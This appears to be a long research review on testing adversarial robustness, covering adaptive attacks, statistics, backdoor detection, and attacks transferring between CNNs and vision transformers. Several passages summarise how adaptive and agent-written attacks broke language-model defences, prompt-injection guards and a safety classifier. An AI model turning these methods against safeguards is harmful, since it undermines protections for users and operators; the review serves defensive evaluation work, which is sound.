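Using the same training recipe for every model can make the comparison unfair. A learning rate chosen for a ResNet may suit a ViT badly, in which case the ViT's low robust accuracy reflects poor training. Reporting clean accuracy for all four models would reveal this. The tester can also compare the architectures using the best recipe found for each with the same amount of tuning.

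### Re-tune the attack and the defence

An attack's settings, such as its step size and number of steps, were chosen for older models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues expect any change to the architecture or training to affect how well an attack works. If the tester keeps the old settings, the attack may fail on the new model only because it is poorly tuned, and the defence will look stronger than it is. Defences have settings too, such as how many channels to prune, and the tester should put similar effort into tuning the attack and the defence. The tester should use separate images for tuning and for the final measurement.

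A weak attack usually leaves traces. The table lists several checks from Carlini, Athalye and colleagues.

| What the tester sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The attack fails on an undefended copy of the new model | The attack doesn't work on this architecture, so its failure reveals nothing about the defence |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The attack stopped too early |
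| One large step works better than many small ones | The step size is wrong or the gradient is misleading |
| Accuracy stays above guessing when the attacker may change the image almost without limit | The attack contains an error or the gradient is misleading |
| An attack that uses no gradients, or examples made on a similar model, work better than the white-box attack | The defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness |

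Testing the attack on an undefended copy of the model matters most when the architecture is new. If the attack can't fool an undefended ViT, the tester has to fix the attack before using it to measure any defence.

### Run an adaptive attack

The tester should try to design a new attack as well as tune an existing one, assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out from the model's answers. For example, the defender may use fresh random numbers for every input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, since the attacker could find it by subtraction.

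An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including any filter before or after the model, and its objective is chosen to suit the defence. If the defence rejects suspicious images, for instance, the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. If the defence is adversarial training, the tester should include attacks that weren't used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only the attack used in training.

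Recent defences for language models show how misleading results can be without adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* tuned and scaled up general attack techniques against 12 of these defences, and in most cases the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive testing is still limited for defences of web agents, which are AI systems that browse websites for a user. The developers of one defence tested it against a single fixed instruction aimed at its guard, and the developers of another didn't consider tailored attacks.

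Testing with several attacks is better than testing with one only if the attacks differ. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Researchers used two automated tools to attack a small language model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. Retraining on one tool's 7,132 attacks left the model easier to hijack than retraining on the other's 4,282 (19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11). The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks.

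When the tester does have different attacks, robust accuracy should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σₓ minₐ [f(a(x)) = y]

Here n is the number of images, a runs over the attacks, and the bracket equals one if the model still gives the correct label y and zero if it doesn't. If two attacks each fool the model on half of the images, but on opposite halves, the formula gives a robust accuracy of zero, which is right because an attacker could try both. Reporting either attack alone would give 50 per cent.

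### Repeat the test and apply a fixed rule

A measured accuracy depends partly on which test images were used. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is about 3.1 points either way. The margin for the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 1,000 images is about 4.4 points. In the hypothetical example, the one-point differences between ResNet and ViT could easily be due to chance, but the gains of eight and ten points from the new recipe are too large to be.

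Testing both models on the same images usually narrows the margin of error, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the ViT alone is right on 150 of 1,000 images and the ResNet alone on 60, the difference is nine points and the margin of error is about 2.8 points.

Small tests leave much more room for chance. The 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40 differ by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 21 points if the counts are independent. That comparison alone can't rule out luck, although the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. Rare events also need large samples. An attack that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 0.3 per cent. In membership inference, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means one false positive among 1,000 records that weren't in the training data.

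These margins leave out differences between training runs. Two models trained from different random seeds can differ in robustness even on the same test images, and adding more images won't remove that variation. If five runs have a standard deviation of two points, the 95 per cent margin for their average is about 2.5 points. An attack that starts from a random point also needs to be run with several seeds. If the ranking of two methods changes from seed to seed, the tester can't report that one is better than the other.

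Finally, the tester should choose a numerical threshold for "about as well as originally reported" before seeing the results. One possible rule is that a defence carries over if its robust accuracy on the new model is no more than five points below the original. If the original figure was 48 per cent, the threshold is 43. With a margin of error of 3.1 points, a measurement of 47 per cent lies wholly above the threshold, so the defence carries over. At 39 per cent the whole range is below the threshold, so it doesn't. At 45 per cent the range includes the threshold, so the test is inconclusive. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 9,600 images, nearly the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

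The rule should also limit the loss of clean accuracy and require an improvement over the undefended model. If a new model has 42 per cent robust accuracy without the defence and 47 per cent with it, the defence adds only five points, even though 47 per cent is close to the original figure. A tester who picks the threshold after seeing the results, or keeps adding seeds until the results look good, can make almost any method appear to work on the new model.

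### What happened on public models

In SecurityNet, Zhang, Li and colleagues did parts of this procedure on a large scale. They ran well-known attacks and defences on models that other people had trained for high accuracy.

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in a finished model. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it reports a backdoor. It flagged 20.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7 per cent of the SVHN models, all of which were presumably clean. Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the patterns and concluded that the alarms were false. One pattern traced the shape of a bird for the bird class and another covered most of a figure 8, so neither was a small hidden trigger.

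Such a false-alarm rate would make the method hard to use for screening. If one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor and Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor, only about one alarm in 22 would be real at the CIFAR-10 rate. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues used the default threshold, and a re-tuned one might do better. Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms, but the test included no models with backdoors, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored just as well.

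Model stealing also did worse than earlier research suggested. The attacker queried each target with half of its own training data and trained a ResNet-18 on the outputs. On average, the copies were 95 per cent as accurate as the originals on SVHN, 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and only 50 per cent on ImageNet. The copy of RegNetY-320, which has 145 million parameters, classified 25.6 per cent of images correctly.

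The target may have looked strong only because the attack was weak. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained every copy for 30 passes at the same learning rate. When they used a larger network than ResNet-18 for the copies, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by nearly half on average, which suggests that the larger copies needed different training. An earlier team had more success in stealing models that classify bird species, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute to its use of pretrained networks. The experiment shows that a standard attack failed on a large, accurate model, but a well-tuned attack might still succeed.

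The membership inference results look more like an effect of the training recipe. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the better of two attacks had an AUC of about 0.565, barely above guessing, whereas earlier papers reported much higher figures on the same datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues think this is probably because the public models were more accurate and overfitted less.

### When the claim itself changes meaning

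All these steps assume that success means the same thing on both models, as it does for a ResNet and a ViT that classify the same pictures. The assumption fails when someone applies a claim about image classifiers to a language model. A picture of a cat has one correct label, and a limit on pixel changes ensures that the altered picture still shows a cat, but a request to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, and an attacker can write anything.

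Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that security problems have therefore become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that researchers can't easily say which attacks should count. A model that repeats a harmful sentence at a user's request has produced harmful text, but nobody has learned of a new weakness. Even membership in the training data becomes unclear, because a language model may know the plot of a novel from reviews without having trained on the book.

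The problems are harder to solve for text because it is discrete and the space of possible prompts is practically endless, so following a gradient works less well than it does on images. Rando and colleagues note that people still found better jailbreaks by hand than automated methods did. Defenders can sometimes prove that an image model is safe against any attack within a set limit, but they can't do this for text because the attacker has no such limit.

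Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which makes evaluation less reliable. Some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model may miss the same harmful answers as the judge and still score almost perfectly. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may test different systems under the same name. A proper backdoor experiment compares models trained with and without the poisoned data, which could cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

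Some threat definitions carry over to newer models better than others. The goal of a prompt injection is often concrete, such as making an agent send an email, and a tester can check whether the email was sent. But there is no natural limit for the tester to set on the hidden text.

One reply to this argument is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, so greater difficulty doesn't mean they are failing. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model must refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split such a request into innocent-looking questions.

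The reply with the most direct evidence is that newer models are harder to attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from July 2026 for attackers who had up to 15 attempts. They succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, compared with 5.9 per cent for another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5. Progress was uneven, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0 per cent, only slightly below its predecessor's 20.8 per cent. The number of attempts also matters, as a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only 3.1 per cent of the time. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but see little improvement in the worst case. A low success rate on one benchmark is compatible with both views.

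A tester who applies a method to a language model has to state a new claim that specifies a fixed model version, a set of tasks, the number of attempts and a way of judging success. The percentage from the published result can't serve as a benchmark for the new one. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, comparable to the limit on how much an attack may change an image's pixels.

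### Automating the attack

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and researchers have been trying to hand the work to AI agents. In 2025, AutoAdvExBench measured how well this worked. An agent received the code of a defence for image classifiers and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a set limit. The attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level. The benchmark contained 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which were known defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

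In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 18 of 24. The agents worked in four stages, which show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences to process images correctly and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. In one failed attempt, an agent found a part with no gradient and invented one that only added up the pixels.

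No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version, so they never properly tested the defences. Their failure is not evidence that those defences are robust.

The agents improved within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the real defences and 79 per cent of the exercises. All the agents together broke 37 and 87 per cent respectively. These figures are now out of date, but newer ones for the same test are hard to find. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

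Newer agents have gone further and invented attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents 33 published methods for attacking language models and had them write better ones. Against a safety classifier from OpenAI, the best published method succeeded on 48 per cent of 40 test requests. Two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced quite different algorithms, which succeeded on 75 and 80 per cent. Another algorithm, which the agents developed on small, unrelated models, succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier automated method succeeded 82 per cent of the time against that model.

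Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods, which is much of what an old attack needs when the model changes. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. But its agents had full access to the target's weights and a precisely defined goal, such as making the model print one particular word. Where success depends on a judgement about harm, the agent first needs a reliable way to score its own attempts.

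## Adversarial examples and adversarial training on transformers

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for making adversarial examples, should be one of the easiest to move to a new architecture. It needs only the gradient of the model's loss, which transformers have just as CNNs do. Even so, researchers disagreed for several years about whether transformers resist the attack better than CNNs.

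### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts from an ordinary image and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the loss, which grows as the model gives y a lower probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss would change with each pixel value. One round has four steps:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
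2. Work backwards through the network to find out, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range.

The attack succeeds if the model no longer outputs y after the last round. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) used a limit ε of 4/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten rounds. A pixel can reach its limit in two rounds, and in the other eight it can move back if the gradient changes sign. The same update works against image generators if the attacker replaces L with the denoising loss.

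The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a single round with a step of size ε. It takes little computing but can give badly misleading results. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with a limit of about 8/255. One of them, a large ResNet pretrained on millions of images, had 85.2 per cent robust accuracy under FGSM and zero under PGD. The largest ViT fell from 56.3 to 1.2 per cent. Judged by FGSM alone, both models would have seemed fairly robust, and the ResNet more so than the ViT.

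Neither cutting the image into patches nor using attention appears to stop PGD from working on a ViT. Cutting and multiplying by a matrix are linear operations, so the gradient still reaches every pixel. Attention makes each pixel's gradient depend on every other patch, but it consists of products and a softmax, which are smooth. Mahmood and colleagues checked whether attention hid the gradient by running an attack designed for models with misleading gradients. That attack left one ViT with 20.3 per cent robust accuracy, while ordinary PGD left it with none, so the ordinary gradient was evidently good enough.

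The third is the lack of batch normalisation. This makes little difference to an attack on a finished model, because a trained CNN uses fixed averages. It matters more during adversarial training, when a CNN's averages for each mini-batch come partly or wholly from attacked images. Some researchers keep separate averages for clean and attacked images. A ViT avoids this problem because it normalises each token using only that token's own values.

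PGD therefore runs on a ViT without modification, although its settings may need tuning. AutoAttack, the usual test in this literature, avoids most of this tuning by combining four attacks that need no manual settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square, changes random squares of the image without using gradients and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Robust accuracies below are AutoAttack results unless stated otherwise.

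### The early claim that transformers are more robust

Shao, Shi and colleagues (March 2021) reported in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that ViTs were much more robust than CNNs. They attacked publicly available ImageNet models that had not been adversarially trained. The best ViT had 59.8 per cent robust accuracy, compared with at most 16.7 per cent for the CNNs.

Their explanation is based on frequency, which is how finely a pattern varies across the image. They split PGD's perturbations into fine-grained and coarse parts and attacked the models with each part separately. ViTs were especially resistant to the fine-grained part, which suggests they rely less on small textures. Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT raised its accuracy on unperturbed images but made it less robust.

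A month later, Mahmood and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Under the two strongest of their six attacks, every ViT and CNN they tested had zero robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The size of the perturbation explains much of this disagreement. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested at ε = 0.001, as Shao and colleagues had, and then at the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255, about 16 times larger. At ε = 0.001, the small transformer DeiT-S had 22.1 per cent robust accuracy and a ResNet-50 had 17.8 per cent. At 4/255, both had zero. An advantage that exists only at ε = 0.001 has little value for security, because a change that small is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, and saving the attacked image in that format would usually undo it.

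Bai and colleagues also objected that the early comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT with 86 million, and the models differed in training data, augmentation and number of training passes. Bai and colleagues instead compared two models of similar size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8 per cent for DeiT-S and 76.9 per cent for ResNet-50. The gap at ε = 0.001 was only four points.

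Shao and colleagues compared models whose designers had tuned them separately, arguing that a shared training recipe may suit one architecture badly. That is a reasonable way to find out which available model is more robust, but it can't show that attention is the reason for the difference.

Adversarial patches provide the clearest case of a robustness advantage that was credited to the transformer architecture but came from the training recipe. Bai and colleagues let an attacker paste four textured patches over at most a tenth of the image. DeiT-S classified 47.7 per cent of images correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7 per cent. But DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1 per cent, and adding random colour and shape changes raised it to 52.4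 per cent.

### Adversarial training with matched recipes

Since ordinary training leaves both families defenceless at 4/255, the more useful comparison is between adversarially trained models. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ that increases the loss on each training image the most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on these perturbed images. Researchers can't solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with a few steps of PGD, commonly one to three on ImageNet.

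The adversarial training formula doesn't involve convolution, but Bai and colleagues' first attempt to train DeiT-S with it failed. Robust accuracy against five-step PGD was only about 4 per cent, because strong augmentation combined with adversarial perturbations made the training images too hard to learn from. When the team increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy rose to about 44 per cent. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first run that adversarial training doesn't work on transformers.

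The ResNet became unstable or collapsed when trained with the transformer's optimiser or augmentation, but it improved greatly when Bai and colleagues replaced its activation function, ReLU, with the transformer's, GELU. Both functions are applied to the values inside the network. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its gradient jumps at zero. GELU is a smooth curve, and its smoother gradient helps the inner attack find better training examples.

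| Adversarially trained model | Ordinary accuracy | 100-round PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

DeiT-S trained with the CNN's optimiser and light augmentation had 31.9 per cent robust accuracy against 100-round PGD, close to the ReLU ResNet's 32.3 per cent, so the two architectures were about equally robust in both their weakest and strongest versions. Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of a model's architecture. Their result therefore shows that the gain didn't require attention, not that architecture makes no difference.

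Later tests found a difference between the same two models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) attacked them with kinds of perturbation they hadn't seen in training. When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (at most 2) instead of the change to each pixel value, the transformer had 41.4 per cent robust accuracy and the ResNet had 18.2. When the limit applied to the sum of all changes, the figures were 21.8 and 3.9 per cent. The transformer's robustness therefore generalised better. Attention may not be the reason, because a modern CNN from another team did slightly better than this transformer against the Euclidean attack and equally well against the other.

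### The effect of the first layer

That modern CNN was a ConvNeXt, a ResNet redesigned with ideas from transformers, including larger filters and an input cut into patches. Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with ViT and varied the first layer and the training recipe separately. They replaced the ViT's usual first layer, which cuts the image into 16 × 16 patches, with four small convolutional layers that shrink the image in stages to the right number of tokens. This convolutional stem added fewer than a million parameters to the 22-million-parameter model. ConvNeXt starts with 4 × 4 patches and needed only two such layers.

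The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255. Each row adds one change to the recipe in the row above.

| Recipe | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 passes | 31.8% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained model | 39.1% | 44.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
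| 300 passes | 44.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.5% |

The recipe made the largest difference, adding about 12 points to the ordinary ViT. The stem added four points to the fully trained ViT and about one to the ConvNeXt, which reduced the gap between the two families from 4.6 points to 1.4. The starting weights also solved the instability that Bai and colleagues had encountered. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the first pass because their model already classified clean images well. A ConvNeXt with random starting weights failed to train under the same augmentation.

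The stem helped even more against attacks not used in training. With the best recipe, it raised the ViT's robust accuracy from 37.5 to 50.4 per cent under the Euclidean limit and from 15.1 to 26.7 per cent under the limit on the sum of changes. ConvNeXt gained about ten points under each limit. Singh and colleagues don't know why such a small architectural change has this effect.

These results seem to contradict Shao and colleagues, who found that convolutional blocks made ViTs less robust. But Shao and colleagues tested ordinarily trained models against very small perturbations, while Singh and colleagues trained theirs adversarially and attacked them with perturbations up to the standard limit. A design that helps an undefended model may not help a defended one, so the many early results on ordinary ViTs apply only to a limited extent to defended systems.

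### Adversarial training at larger scale

The two families remained close in robustness when the models were larger. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, each with a convolutional stem and nearly 90 million parameters, reached 56.1 and 54.7 per cent robust accuracy after 250 passes through the training data. ViT-B was again ahead against attacks not used in training, with 56.3 per cent to ConvNeXt-B's 49.1 under the Euclidean limit. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither is the clear winner.

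*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 models, including adversarially trained versions of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. At 4/255, the most robust transformer, Swin-L, had 62.3 per cent robust accuracy, and the most robust CNN, ConvNeXt-L, had 60.1 per cent. The test used 1,000 images, so this gap could be due to chance. The differences within each family were much larger. Among models of similar size, the plain ViT-B had 49.7 per cent, ConvNeXt-B 56.8 and Swin-B 57.3. The specific type of transformer is therefore a better predictor of a model's robustness than the fact that it is a transformer.

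The study attributes the advantage of the newer designs to features that Swin and ConvNeXt share, such as the patch-based input and having fewer activation and normalisation layers. This is a plausible explanation for the rankings, but the study didn't test it by removing these features one at a time. The first-layer experiment by Singh and colleagues is also evidence against crediting the patch-based input, since replacing the patches with convolutions improved robustness.

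The study tested parts of the training recipe one at a time on the smaller Swin-S. Without any of the usual additions, the model had 48.7 per cent robust accuracy. Random image transformations added one percentage point, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, added 5.2. Softening the labels and averaging the weights over time brought the total to 55.6 per cent. Weight decay, a standard way to prevent overfitting, slightly reduced robustness here, although it had helped in earlier work on the small images of CIFAR-10.

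More pretraining didn't reliably help either. Starting Swin-B from weights pretrained on 14 million images sped up training but left robust accuracy almost unchanged (57.4 per cent compared with 57.3). Starting ViT-B from the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7 to 42.8 per cent. Many current systems build on encoders like this, so their owners can't assume a larger or more capable starting model will be easier to defend.

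RobustBench, the public ranking of defended models, shows how far newer architectures have displaced the ResNet. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list these positions for ImageNet at 4/255:

| Rank | Model | Type | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 59.6% |
| 2 | ConvNeXtV2 and Swin-L combined | Both | 394 million | 58.5% |
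| 3 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 million | 58.5% |
| 12 | ViT-S with convolutional stem | Transformer | 23 million | 48.1% |
| 18 | ResNet-50 | CNN | 26 million | 35.0% |
| 21 | ResNet-18 | CNN | 12 million | 25.3% |

The first and third models come from the same research project and are nearly the same size. They differ by about one point, whereas the small ViT beats the ResNet-50 by 13 points. A modern CNN the same size as Swin-L has almost all of Swin-L's 25-point advantage over ResNet-50, so comparing only Swin-L with ResNet-50 would overstate the effect of attention.

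The ranking also depends on a few sets of weights. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that in February 2025, seven of the top 24 models were Swin and ConvNeXt models from that project or models built on them. The study still used Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as two of its four main robust classifiers.

Adversarial training therefore carries over from CNNs to vision transformers, and the best transformers gain at least as much from it as the best CNNs. Its limitations carry over too. At a limit of 4/255, the leading model still misclassifies about four images in ten under attack. Robustness falls quickly as the limit grows, and the best model that Singh and colleagues trained for 8/255 had 33.2 per cent robust accuracy. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained Swin-L classified 78.7 per cent of clean ImageNet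 images correctly, compared with 86.3 per cent for the ordinary version.

### Transfer between CNNs and transformers

An attacker who cannot access a model's weights can run PGD on another model, called the surrogate, and use the resulting examples against the target. Mahmood and colleagues found that such examples often transferred poorly between model families, and that the success rate depended on the direction of transfer. Examples made on a pretrained ResNet fooled the large ViT 5.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 per cent on ImageNet. In the other direction, the rates were 42.5 and 34.3 per cent.

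Li, Domico and colleagues later measured the same asymmetry on six models: one plain ViT, two ResNets and three models they classed as hybrids, including Swin and DeiT. They trained only a new final layer on each pretrained model, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10, another set of small photographs. They attacked the 19,367 test images that all six models classified correctly. Examples made on the ViT transferred 25.7 per cent better than average, and examples made on other models transferred to the ViT 56.7 per cent worse than average.

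These two percentages are based on normalised transfer scores, not attack success rates. For each surrogate, Li, Domico and colleagues took the square root of the sum of its five squared transfer rates to the other models. They did the same for each target and then normalised the scores. On CIFAR-100, the ViT scored 0.88 as a surrogate, compared with an average of 0.59 for the ResNets. As a target, it scored 0.30 and the ResNets 0.96, where a lower score means that fewer adversarial examples fooled the model. The sample included only one plain ViT, which had more parameters than either ResNet, so the result may reflect that particular model as much as its architecture.

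A larger benchmark supports part of the finding. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested more than 30 attack methods on ImageNet, using ten surrogate models and a perturbation limit of 8/255. With one strong attack, adversarial examples transferred more easily from a ViT to CNNs than from a ResNet-50 to transformers. Examples made on the ViT reduced CNNs' accuracy to 28–37 per cent, while those made on the ResNet-50 reduced transformers' accuracy to 37–48 per cent.

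However, the advantage of transformer surrogates depended on the attack. With a basic iterative attack, the ResNet-50 was a slightly better surrogate than the ViT. Its examples left the other models with 87.8 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 90.3 per cent for the ViT's. With a stronger attack that added random noise and transformations to the image in every round, the ViT was better, at 32.7 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent for the ResNet-50. The surrogate's training also mattered. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently, and under one attack their examples left other models with 36, 19 and 25 per cent accuracy respectively.

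*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how much the choice of attack affects transfer from a CNN to transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, with perturbations of up to 16/255, and tested them on other models. The table gives averages for three other CNNs and four transformers, with a separate column for one of the four, the plain ViT.

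| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success on other CNNs | Success on transformers | Success on plain ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 29% | 12% | 8% |
| Iterative attack with momentum | 50% | 23% | 15% |
| GRA, a stronger recent attack | 83% | 63% | 46% |

Examples made with the basic attack worked more than twice as often on CNNs as on transformers, while those made with GRA worked about 1.3 times as often. The plain ViT seemed to resist CNN-made examples largely because the older attacks were weak, although some of the gap remains. The momentum attack, which keeps part of the previous rounds' direction in each new step, was long a common baseline, so older transfer results probably exaggerate how well transformers are protected.

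Attackers can also adapt the method to a ViT surrogate. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) describes an attack that ignores the gradient through the attention weights and changes only some of the patches in each round. Both steps keep the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate. The attack transferred much better in tests on eight ViTs and seven CNNs, including between the two families.

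Adversarial training changes the pattern again. *Defense That Attacks* gives results at 16/255 for small surrogates and larger targets, all trained on ImageNet. Averaging its results by family gives the accuracy that the targets kept:

| Surrogate and target | Both ordinarily trained | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27% | 9% |
| CNN to ViT | 52% | 19% |
| ViT to CNN | 41% | 24% |
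| ViT to ViT (one pair) | 34% | 7% |

Among ordinarily trained models, adversarial examples again transferred more easily from the ViT to CNNs than from CNNs to the ViT. The reverse was true among adversarially trained models, so the asymmetry isn't a fixed property of transformers. Transfer within an architecture family was stronger than transfer between families in every case. The sample is lopsided, with only one ViT target and one ViT surrogate, a tiny model with 5.7 million parameters.

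*Defense That Attacks* also measured the white-box robustness of its 36 adversarially trained models. Under 20 rounds of PGD at 4/255, ResNet-50 had 13.2 per cent robust accuracy and ViT-Base 13.7, while several newer CNNs reached 18 or 19 per cent. These figures are consistent with the 35 per cent and more reported elsewhere, because the models were trained against perturbations of only 2/255, half the size of those in the attack. The CNNs and transformers were also trained with different optimisers and schedules, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about architecture.

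Because adversarial examples transfer poorly between CNNs and transformers, one simple defence is to run one of each side by side. Mahmood and colleagues found that this pair was very robust to black-box attacks and lost no accuracy on unmodified images. They then broke it with a white-box attack that combines the gradients of both models and uses the ViT's attention to weight the pixels. The defence therefore works only if the attacker can't obtain the weights, and newer transfer attacks may have weakened it even in that case.

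### Black-box attacks on strong defences

Most studies of black-box attacks test them on undefended models. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 such attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255. Some only transfer examples made on other models, while others query the target and use its outputs to refine the attack. The best attacks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time against an undefended ResNet-50, but all succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time against one with ordinary adversarial training. More rounds or queries made little difference in most cases.

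The team then attacked the leading RobustBench models.

| Attack at 4/255 | Success on ResNet-50, adversarially trained | Success on ConvNeXt-L | Success on Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, transferred | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Square, using queries only | 16.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack, with full access | 43.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were equally hard to attack, which agrees with their similar white-box results. Larger versions of these models were more robust to AutoAttack but not to black-box attacks. The combined model ranked second on RobustBench did worse than its rank suggests, and worse than old adversarially trained ResNets against several attacks. It mixes a robust model with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that examples made on ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary component.

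Transfer attacks did so badly partly because the surrogates had no defence. With adversarially trained surrogates, one attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5 to 8.2 per cent, and another's from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent. Publishing a robust model therefore gives attackers a better surrogate to use against other robust models. *Defense That Attacks* reports a much stronger version of the same effect at a perturbation size of 16/255.

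The two studies disagree about undefended targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained surrogates worked better than ordinary ones even against ordinary models, reducing their accuracy to 26.6 per cent rather than 32.9. Djilani and colleagues found that such surrogates worked much worse, with one attack's success on an ordinary ResNet-50 falling from 81 to 18 per cent. This may be because the first study allowed perturbations four times as large and used surrogates that were only mildly robust, having trained at 2/255. A very robust surrogate responds mainly to broad changes in the image, which small perturbations may not be enough to produce.

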